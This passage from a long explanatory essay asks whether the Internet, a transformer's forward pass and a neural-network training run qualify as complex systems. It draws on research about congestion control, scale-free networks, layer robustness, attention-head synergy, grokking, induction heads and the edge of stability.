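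The collapse supports the first half of his argument. TCP's designers could specify how a sender should behave without knowing how thousands of senders would affect each other's delays, and the flaw appeared only in use. Unlike a chip's designers, they could not specify all the traffic between the parts.

The repair fits Bar-Yam's argument less well. The window rule and slow start took three lines of code each, and Jacobson found them by measuring the network and applying control theory, not by letting many variants compete. They were also easy to introduce because the Internet is modular, so the senders could change without changing the routers. There was still some of the parallel effort that Bar-Yam recommends, since Raj Jain and colleagues at the computer company DEC had already devised nearly the same window rule, which Jacobson copied. Their version needed an extra bit in every packet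 and changes to every router, while his relied on packet losses that happened anyway. The episode suggests that engineers can divide up the work of building a system even when they can't predict how the parts will behave together, but that they then have to observe the whole system in use and correct it.

### Where the most connected machines are

Researchers have also debated whether the Internet's layout organised itself. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) describes a model in which a network grows one node at a time. The chance that a new node links to an existing one is proportional to the number of links that node already has, so a node with ten links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with a single link. Most nodes end up with few links, and a handful, called hubs, end up with very many. In this model, the share of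 nodes with k links falls off as 1/k³. Networks in which this share follows a power law are called scale-free.

Albert and colleagues predicted that scale-free networks would survive random failures, which mostly hit nodes with few links, but not attacks on the hubs. This weakness became known as the Internet's Achilles' heel. They tested the prediction on a map of 6,209 autonomous systems, each a network under one organisation's control. Removing a random 2.5% of the systems did not change the average number of steps between the rest. Removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and removing about 3% in this way broke the map into fragments.

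A group of engineers and mathematicians replied that the Internet's physical layout reflects design. They relied on highly optimised tolerance, a framework that Doyle had developed with the physicist Jean Carlson. It treats a system's structure as the result of pursuing several goals at once, with limited components and under uncertain conditions. Such a system copes well with the disturbances that shaped it but may be very fragile to others. The optimisation can be imperfect, and biological evolution can carry it out without a designer. This optimisation can also produce power laws.

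A router is limited mainly by how many packets it can process per second, so it can serve a few fast links or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so providers combine traffic from many users near the edge and send it over a few fast links. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005), Doyle, Alderson and colleagues therefore expected the most connected routers to be at the edge, where losing one would cut off only local users. The scale-free account put them in the core, where losing a few would break up the network.

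Doyle and colleagues compared the two layouts in small model networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links. With realistic limits on the routers, the designed network carried about 118 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs, which became bottlenecks. Even after substantial damage, the designed network outperformed the intact hub network. They also measured how strongly well-connected nodes link to each other. For every link, they multiplied the numbers of links of the two nodes it joins, then added up the products. On a scale where the hub network scores 1, a network typical of preferential growth scored 0.61 and the designed one 0.34. When they swapped the designed network's links at random, its performance quickly fell, so chance is unlikely to produce such a layout.

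The real router data came from Abilene, an American academic network that published full details of its equipment. Its backbone connected 11 cities with fast links and had no hubs. Routers with many connections existed only in the local networks at its edge. Doyle and colleagues report that regional academic networks and commercial providers follow the same pattern, but commercial providers keep their exact layouts secret, so the evidence about them is less direct.

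Earlier surveys had found hubs in the core because they collected their data with traceroute, a program that lists the addresses along a packet's path. *Mathematics and the Internet* (Willinger, Alderson and Doyle, 2009) explains that one router can have several addresses and so appear as several machines. Some providers also use technology that hides their internal layout, which makes a network spread across a country look like a single machine with a huge number of links.

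This settles the question better for routers than for autonomous systems. Albert and colleagues had tested a map of organisations, in which a link is a business relationship and a node may contain many routers in many cities, so removing a node does not represent the failure of one machine. Willinger and colleagues consider the older data on autonomous systems unreliable too, but later work has found similar patterns there. *A hop away from everywhere* (2023), which studied long-distance links over seven years, found that a power law fitted the connections between autonomous systems better than the main alternative, a log-normal distribution, but its result for routers was inconclusive. *The Landscape of Fairness* (2025) found that the densely connected core of an August 2025 map responded to changes much like a network grown by preferential attachment.

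Both accounts can therefore be partly right. Each provider plans its own backbone, but no one plans the overall map that the providers' agreements create. As with the 6502, a power law doesn't show which process produced it. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) adds that a power law implies that some nodes have many links, but not that those nodes hold the network together. The fragility that Doyle and colleagues consider most serious comes from the Internet's protocols and has little to do with its layout. The protocols let the Internet work around a machine that stops, but they are vulnerable to a machine that keeps running and abuses them, as in the spread of computer worms.

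### Thirteen properties of complex software

So far the Internet passes a test written for complex systems of every kind. *Towards a Definition of Complex Software System* (Žižka, Rossi and Pitner, 2023) adapts such tests to software. It lists thirteen properties, drawn partly from the 2013 essay by Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner, and classes them as necessary, sufficient or representative. A complex software system must have all the necessary properties, but having them doesn't prove that it is complex. Any one sufficient property would prove it. Representative properties are typical of complex systems but neither necessary nor sufficient.

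| Property | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Necessary | The system has many components |
| Communication | Necessary | The components can communicate |
| Similarity | Representative | The components are similar |
| Changing interactions | Necessary | The strength of interactions changes over time |
| States | Necessary | Each component has states |
| Co-evolution | Representative | States and interactions change each other |
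| Context-dependence | Representative | Activity in one layer of the system depends on the other layers |
| Algorithmic nature | Representative | The system changes in discrete steps |
| Path-dependence | Representative | Its later behaviour depends on its history |
| Disorder | Necessary | It is disordered and out of equilibrium |
| Robust order | Necessary | Its overall patterns persist although the parts interact in a disordered way |
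| Memory | Necessary | Its structure preserves information about its past |
| System of systems | Sufficient | It consists of complex software systems |

The list is more useful for ruling systems out than for identifying complex ones. Its only sufficient property applies to systems made of complex software systems, so it can't be used without already knowing that the parts are complex. Žižka and colleagues say only that it may be possible to show even this property. The list has no separate entry for feedback, which drove both the collapse and the repair. The closest entry is co-evolution, which is listed only as representative. Žižka and colleagues expect later research to revise the list.

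Žižka and colleagues use the Internet to show that whether a system is complex can depend on what its boundary includes. If the boundary includes people, the Internet has changing interactions, a necessary property of a complex software system, because developers, companies and communities keep connecting services in new ways. If it excludes people, Žižka and colleagues think the Internet might lack this property, in which case it would not be a complex software system.

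That depends on what counts as an interaction. They quote a textbook that relates the strength of an interaction to the quantity exchanged. By that measure the property holds without human intervention, since TCP changes how much data each computer sends from one round trip to the next. If an interaction means a connection between two networks, their doubt is more reasonable. Routers can choose a different path among existing links, but people have to lay a cable or sign an agreement to add a new connection.

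Žižka and colleagues go further and suggest that purely technical complex software systems, with people outside the boundary, might not exist. The 1986 collapse is evidence against this. People started the transfers, but the computers and routers then produced the runaway congestion, and later the recovery, by themselves.

Neural networks are their example of robust order in software. The weights may start out random, and learning turns this disorder into patterns and structures, although they say that a network examined neuron by neuron will still be disordered. They offer this as an illustration and measure neither the order nor the disorder. The example also draws the system boundary in two different places, since the order forms during a training run but the neurons they describe belong to the trained network. Neurons that look disordered may still have definite functions, as the 6502's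 transistors do.

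## A trained language model computing one next word

The narrowest boundary takes in only a trained network during one forward pass, and leaves out sampling, training and users.

The case against calling this a complex system is that the model computes a fixed function, p = f(x, θ), where x is the text, θ the weights and p the list of probabilities for the next word. Information moves through the layers in one direction and each layer runs once, so no layer's output comes back to it. The weights don't change, so the network learns nothing from the text. Given the same text again, it produces the same probabilities, apart from small numerical errors. With billions of weights, the function is very intricate, but it doesn't organise itself during the computation.

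### Nonlinearity and sensitivity

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, but argues that its abilities are emergent in the same way as properties of natural complex systems. Each artificial neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be no more powerful than one layer, because multiplying by a matrix A and then by a matrix B is the same as multiplying once by BA. Nonlinear layers don't merge like this, and enough of them can approximate almost any function.

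According to Havlík, nonlinearity also makes networks, like the weather, extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training had as much effect as choosing an entirely new set of starting weights. He concludes that nobody can work out a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or vice versa, and compares this to weak emergence.

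Much of this argument also applies to systems that hardly anyone would call complex. Logic gates are nonlinear, and so is a cryptographic hash function, a short program that turns any file into a code of fixed length. The function is also extremely sensitive, since changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code. Engineers designed every step of the program, but nobody knows how to predict the code without running it. The chaotic pendulum also shows that sensitivity to starting conditions doesn't make a system complex.

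The evidence about sensitivity also concerns a different system, the training run. Summers and Dinneen changed a weight before training, and the many updates that followed amplified the difference. This doesn't show that slightly altering a weight in a finished network would change its probabilities much.

Havlík is more convincing when he says that an ability such as recognising a cat is spread across the weights rather than located in any one neuron or layer. But no single gate in a processor can add two eight-bit numbers either. Engineers decided what each of the processor's gates would do, and nobody did that for the network's weights. That difference concerns how the network was made, and a forward pass would run in exactly the same way if someone had typed the weights in by hand.

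### How nonlinear the layers are

The layers of trained transformers turn out to be less nonlinear than one might expect. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the vectors that enter a layer with the vectors that leave it, in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. Let X and Y be the tables of vectors before and after the layer, each centred on its average and scaled to a total size of one. Their linearity score is

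1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices A. A score of 1 means that multiplying by one matrix reproduces what the layer did to every token. The scores were close to 1 in every model they tested, typically about 0.99.

Much of this comes from the transformer's design. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received, an arrangement called a residual connection, so its output is mostly its input. If the addition is a tenth as long as the incoming vector and uncorrelated with it, it makes up only about 1% of the output's squared length. The score would then be about 0.99 even if no matrix could predict any part of the addition. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the additions were small, and that linearity fell considerably when they scored the additions alone. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score to models that process images as well as text, and also calculates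 it with and without the residual part.

Small nonlinear steps can still matter. In some layers of one OPT model, a matrix predicted the output well for most tokens but very badly for a few. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that these rare, strongly nonlinear responses have a large influence on the model's behaviour. They also trained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors of neighbouring layers closer together. Unexpectedly, the layers became less linear. The average score of a 650-million-parameter model on a set of language tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1, which suggests that the nonlinearity was useful.

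The linearity score describes one layer at a time, but the nonlinearity that matters for complexity belongs to the whole system. Removing several layers together tests this more directly. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports such an experiment on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. It measures the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty −log p, which is lower when the predictions are better. Removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the roughly 18% expected if their effects were independent and therefore multiplied.

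The layers therefore interact, presumably because removing one changes the vectors that later layers work on. Such interaction is on Wiesner and Ladyman's list of products of complexity, but it is only weak evidence that the model is a complex system, since the transistors in a processor interact at least as strongly.

### What happens when parts are missing

The same experiment shows that a transformer can tolerate damage. GPT-2 Medium predicts only slightly worse without one of its 24 layers, while a processor that lost a twenty-fourth of its circuits would probably not work at all. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

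Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark tested this more widely in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They deleted a layer or swapped it with its neighbour in four GPT-2 models and four from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, then ran the altered models on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, except that deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust.

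Lad and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to residual connections. When a layer is missing, the vector built up by earlier layers still reaches the later ones. They suspect that training produces many shallow sub-networks whose combined outputs determine the next token, so losing one rarely changes the result. Experiments on image-recognition networks by Veit and colleagues in 2016 support this, because networks with residual connections still worked after losing a layer and networks without them did not. Engineers had introduced the connections to stop the training signal from fading in deep networks, so the robustness is partly an unintended result of the design.

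How much a layer matters also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time and tested the models on complete tasks. Losing a single layer could sharply lower scores on school mathematics and programming, while summarising stayed largely stable. The position of the critical layers varied between model families. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that early layers matter most for predicting text and retrieving information, and middle and late layers for reasoning and generating answers. However, a worked answer takes many forward passes and one wrong token can spoil it, so a model can fail at mathematics even if each pass has become only slightly worse.

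Some of the robustness arises because later parts of the network compensate for missing ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to make it robust to missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller parts called attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate their own queries, keys and values in parallel. A head's direct effect is how much its output adds directly to the score of the correct next token. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far that score fell. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, something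 later in the network has made up the other 0.3.

For many attention heads in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, later parts of the network compensated when the head was removed. Over a million tokens of ordinary text, this compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, and the network did better without the head.

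Part of the effect comes from the way transformers rescale vectors to a standard size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything else in it, including other heads' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the effect. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add, and cancel less when there is less to cancel. Researchers call this self-repair, but no weights change and the head stays missing. The same fixed function is working on a different internal vector, so the model is robust to the loss rather than adapting to it.

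Networks can also be extremely fragile. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that setting a single weight, which they called a super weight, to zero could ruin a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test and confirmed the effect in two OLMo models and in others from the original study. But zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it, even though the largest in the Qwen model (1.20) was bigger than the largest in the smaller OLMo model (0.83). So a large weight isn't necessarily critical. The test covered only weights chosen for their size, so those two models may still have critical weights elsewhere.

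Razzhigaev and colleagues cite a method that removes a quarter of the parameters from 66-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models while keeping 99% of their accuracy. This is evidence against Havlík's claim that a negligible change to any one weight can significantly affect the whole network. In a trained network, the claim seems true of very few weights, if any.

The combination resembles what Albert and colleagues described in scale-free networks, which are robust to random losses but not to the loss of hubs. But it isn't a reliable sign of complexity, because the 6502 also had some dispensable transistors and some essential ones, though in very different proportions.

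### Information that parts carry only together

Removing a part shows how much the network depends on it, but not whether it works alone or in combination with others. Information theorists have a way to separate the two. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are the states of two parts and Y is an outcome. Partial information decomposition splits what the parts reveal about Y into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

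Redundant information is available from either part, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be random bits and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Either bit alone gives no information about Y, but both together determine it, so the one bit of information they give about Y is all synergistic. In general, mutual information gives only three equations for the four amounts, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them, usually the redundancy. They disagree about which definition is best.

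*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This is a definite criterion that a system can fail. Synergy can't be sufficient for complexity, though, because the adders in the 6502 have plenty of it. When there is no carry from the right, an adder computes exactly the function in the two-bit example.

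Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy in open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of these models, they recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token of 100-token answers. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information was available only from both heads together at one token and remained so at the next. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

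Heads in the middle layers scored as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The same pattern appeared among the experts in DeepSeek's model, which are sub-networks the model uses selectively. Because the score is a difference between ranks, some heads will always score highest. It is more informative that the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, because this means the transformer's layout alone doesn't produce it.

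The synergistic heads also matter for the network's output. Switching off heads in order, from the most synergistic down, changed the next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave the damaged network the text that the intact one had written, so this result concerns single forward passes. In another test, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. They suggest that earlier studies found the middle layers dispensable because the tasks didn't require the network to combine much information. The sharp losses in mathematics and programming after the removal of one layer fit that explanation.

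Unlike the test with switched-off heads, the synergy measurement compares one generated token with the next, so it describes the text-writing loop rather than a single pass. Riedl and Rosas hold that emergent properties unfold over time and are not present in a system's momentary state alone. They also point out that the theory doesn't specify the parts, the outcome or the time step. The study covers only pairs, because the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more parts. It also reduces each head's output to a single number and leaves out the small networks that follow attention, which hold a large share of the weights. Its results are good evidence that training coordinates the heads, but they don't show that a forward pass is a complex system.

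Other researchers have looked for modules. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated the heads as a network and found that the redundant links formed distinct clusters, while the synergistic links connected the heads by shorter routes. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) reports clusters of modules in Llama, Llama Chat and Vicuna, linked more closely within each cluster than between clusters. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses methods adapted from brain-scan analysis and reports many groups of neurons that work together.

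These findings make modularity plausible, but Wiesner and Ladyman warn that there is usually more than one way to divide a network into clusters, so different algorithms may give different results. The 6502 study showed that methods from neuroscience can find patterns in a machine without revealing how it works. The evidence for modularity would be more convincing if several methods identified the same modules and disabling each module removed its predicted function.

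### Whether depth can stand in for time

A forward pass easily has enough elements and interactions to meet two of Wiesner and Ladyman's conditions. It also shows nonlinearity and robustness of function, and probably modularity, so it has more products of complexity than their test requires. It is at best a weak case of adaptive behaviour, because earlier prompts don't change how it responds to a new one. Its weights preserve information about the training text, but training itself lies outside the system's boundary.

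The other conditions are harder to meet. The network needs electricity and text from outside, but it has no continuing activity between passes for them to sustain, so openness is doubtful. The pass involves no randomness, and software runs the layers in a fixed order. Wiesner and Ladyman also count disorder in a network's structure, and a table of trained weights looks irregular. But by that standard, a processor's wiring might also be disordered.

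Computing one next word most clearly fails the test of feedback, in which earlier interactions change later ones. Someone who considers the model a complex system could reply that its layers act as steps in time. An engineer can write any computation with feedback, run for 96 steps, as a stack of 96 layers with no loops, so the lack of loops in a diagram doesn't settle whether there is feedback. A transformer's layers repeatedly revise the same vectors, and since swapping neighbouring layers does little harm, some of them may be doing similar work.

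But in the written-out version, every layer would have the same weights, because the same parts would be acting again. In GPT-3, each layer has its own weights, so layer 6 is not layer 5 at a later moment. The way attention works is another obstacle. Wiesner and Ladyman illustrate feedback with a standard model of a prey population x and a predator population y, in which ẋ and ẏ are their rates of change:

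ẋ = Ax − Bxy
ẏ = −Cy + Dxy

A and C set how fast each population would grow or shrink alone, while B and D set how strongly each affects the other. If B or D is zero, the influence runs only one way, so there is no feedback. In a model such as GPT-3, the vector at one position in the text can affect the vectors at later positions but never earlier ones, so one of the two influences between any two positions is always zero, however many layers the model has.

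The numbers within a single position's vector affect one another in both directions from layer to layer, but if that counts as feedback, so does the mixing of signals in any circuit with several stages of gates. The number of steps is also fixed, so the network can't keep running until it settles into a stable state, and it can't run away as the Internet's queues did in 1986. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that this fixed depth limits how much information a model can combine in one pass, which would explain why models do better when they write out intermediate steps.

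A single forward pass therefore fails Wiesner and Ladyman's test, and it has less feedback than the 6502 microprocessor. It isn't a complicated system like an airliner either, because no engineer assigned the weights their functions. It may be most like a snowflake, whose order comes from the weather it formed in. The trained network's intricacy could likewise come from training, in which case the complexity would lie in the training process.

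## A training run that turns random weights into a working model

The weights stay fixed during a forward pass but change during a training run. At each step, the current weights determine the errors in the network's predictions, and the training program uses these errors to change every weight slightly. The new weights produce different errors on the next batch of text, which lead to different changes.

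This satisfies Wiesner and Ladyman's feedback condition. They also expect feedback to act on about the same time scale as the system as a whole, and in training it acts at every step.

The smallest example needs only two weights, u and v, connected in series so that an input of 1 produces an output of uv. Suppose the output should be 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Gradient descent, the rule that moves each weight a small step downhill, then gives:

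u ← u + η(1 − uv)v
v ← v + η(1 − uv)u

Each weight appears in the other's equation, as the predators and prey do in theirs. If both weights start at 0.01 and the step size η is 0.1, the output is about 0.01 after 24 steps, 0.17 after 40, 0.51 after 48 and 0.93 after 60. The output barely changes for many steps and then rises rapidly because each weight grows faster as the other gets larger. The rule stays the same throughout. Since a model with only two weights can improve suddenly during training, a sudden improvement is not by itself evidence of complexity.

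A training run also has disorder. The weights have to start at random values. If all the neurons in a layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and stay identical. The training program usually picks each batch of text at random too. The run is also open, because it depends on a supply of text and electricity. If the network predicted every token perfectly, the errors would vanish and the weights would almost stop changing.

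During training, a single program updates all the weights to reduce one number, the loss. This looks like central coordination, which the disorder condition is meant to exclude. The more of the final order the loss determines, the more serious the problem is.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers can watch order form most closely in very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The networks saw part of each table during training and had to fill in the rest.

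In the most dramatic case, division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table. It got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps, but barely improved on the other half until about 100,000 steps. It got nearly all of that half right too at close to 1,000,000 steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their network had one layer with 512 neurons and added numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

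The network had learned to add by rotating. It represents a number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for both numbers. Attention and the neurons then combine them with a standard identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. The final matrices give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

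A single circle would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing all the others improved them, reducing the loss by 70%. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of input pair and possible answer. This explanation is far more complete than the one Jonas and Kording got from the 6502, but the network was tiny and explaining it took a lot of manual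 work.

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could go back and measure how the method had developed during training. One measure was the loss when the network used only those frequencies. Another was the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network could do by memorising alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss using only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Loss on unseen pairs |
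|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The rotation method therefore took about 8,000 epochs to form, while the network's accuracy on unseen pairs barely improved. Accuracy jumped only after the method had formed, as the network was losing what it had memorised.

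Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never generalised late without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. But Power and colleagues switched off weight decay in their division example, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

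This is good evidence of self-organisation. Nobody programmed trigonometry into the network, and the loss measured only how much probability it gave to the right answers. The task didn't determine the five frequencies either. Because 113 is prime, renumbering the symbols can turn any frequency into any other without changing the rules of addition, so all 56 available frequencies are equivalent in the full table. The choice must have come from the random starting weights and the random selection of training pairs, much as Bénard's cells grow from small fluctuations in a fluid.

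The change is less clearly a phase transition. Water freezes when its temperature crosses a threshold, but training time is not a control variable like temperature. The amount of training data is a better candidate. With enough data, the delay disappears, and the loss on training pairs and unseen pairs falls together. With less data, the delay grows steeply. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when they trained on about 25–30% of the entries, each percentage point less data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make it take five to eight times as long. On some tables, the networks failed to generalise even when trained on 95% of the entries. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general theory for predicting when the jump will happen.

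The rotation method also appears outside transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports delayed generalisation and the same kind of trigonometry in an image-generating network that does sums with pictures. The delay may depend on the network's design, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests whether removing a network's freedom to memorise eliminates it. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual set-up. Delays in a language model's training might therefore be much less dramatic.

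### Heads that copy earlier text

The best-known sudden change in the training of language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and the text reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". It relies on an attention head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to that position and copies its token. This works even for repeated sequences of random tokens, so the model has learned a procedure rather than a list of common phrases.

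Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, using the penalty −log p. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the difference was less than 0.15. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, which means the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference then stayed about the same for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes.

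Induction heads formed in the same period, when the loss curve also had a bump. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the bump. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Other evidence suggests that the heads cause the improvement. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, and they never improved much. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a position's key could include part of the previous position's key, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all the ability. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and with only 15 snapshots of training, two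 changes could seem to coincide more closely than they did.

Later studies reproduced the sudden change in controlled settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to label an item using labelled examples in its input. It first chose at random between the two labels it had been shown, then abruptly reached 99.99% accuracy as induction circuits formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises a transformer's weights with 19 numbers. Only three grew large, and together they make up an induction head. When training could change only these three, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

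Three variables that reproduce the whole transition are an excellent coarse-graining. But they also show that the transition, like the rapid rise in the two-weight example, doesn't need many interacting parts. Some changes in a model's organisation also happen gradually during training, such as the formation of the pattern of synergistic and redundant heads that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues described in 2026.

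### Behaviours that nobody designed

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that language models are complex systems because researchers discover their behaviours rather than design them. They adopt the physicist Mark Newman's definition of a complex system as a system of interacting parts that displays emergent behaviour, by which they mean behaviour of the whole that is hard to predict from the dynamics of its parts.

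Holtzman and colleagues' main example of an ability that nobody designed is copying. Engineers had built a copying mechanism into an earlier type of network for summarising articles, but the transformer's designers built no such mechanism. They let each position attend directly to earlier ones so that the computation would run efficiently on parallel hardware. Researchers later noticed that transformers copied names and phrases from their input, and traced this to particular attention heads. That work led to the discovery of induction heads. Holtzman and colleagues note that intended abilities can also fail to appear, since models designed to use very long texts often fail to use the distant parts.

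Language models can be fully simulated, which makes them easier to study than a brain or a city. Researchers can record every number inside a model, know exactly how each state leads to the next, repeat experiments identically, and change the weights of a copy while keeping the original. But they can do little of this if a company offers only online access to the model.

A fully simulable system can still be complex, because a simulation can reproduce behaviour that nobody would have predicted from the parts. But being fully simulable isn't evidence of complexity, since the 6502 microprocessor is also fully simulable.

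Their definition has the same weakness as others that rely on surprise, since copying became much easier to predict once Olsson and colleagues had explained induction heads. It also doesn't require feedback or openness, so it could include a single forward pass. A language model has behaviours that nobody designed, which is a better reason to distinguish it from a microprocessor. But this reason concerns how the weights got their values, so it supports calling the training run complex more than it supports calling the finished model complex.

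### The edge of stability

Training can also regulate itself in a way that nobody planned. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Take a loss with one weight x and constant curvature a, L = ½ax². Its slope is ax, so one step of gradient descent changes x to

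x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

If the curvature is 20 and the step size is 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8. The weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a step size of 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so the weight gets farther away. Gradient descent is stable here only while the curvature is below 2/η, where η is the step size. For a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20.

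A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. The largest curvature determines whether training is stable. Cohen and colleagues found that this curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays at or just above it. They trained one small network on 5,000 pictures with a step size of 0.01, so the limit was 200. After the curvature reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then came back down and continued to fall, though unevenly. If the curvature had been constant, the swings would have kept growing.

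In another run, the curvature had settled near 200 when the researchers reduced the step size, which raised the limit to 300. The curvature immediately began to rise again and stopped only near the new limit. Very small steps can keep the curvature below the limit throughout training, but in one comparison training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

Internet traffic stays close to a link's capacity in a similar way, because senders speed up until a queue overflows and then slow down. Jacobson wrote that rule, whereas the curvature stays near 2/η in training without anyone having written a rule to hold it there. This behaviour also resembles self-organised criticality, except that the engineer sets the limit by choosing the step size η.

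Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which developers almost never do. With random batches, the curvature doesn't settle at a single value, although the step size and batch size still strongly affect it. The behaviour doesn't require a large network. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function that behaves the same way and explained mathematically why its curvature ends up close to 2/η. So the edge of stability shows that training has strong feedback, but it's weak evidence that training is complex.

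### Whether the loss imposes the order

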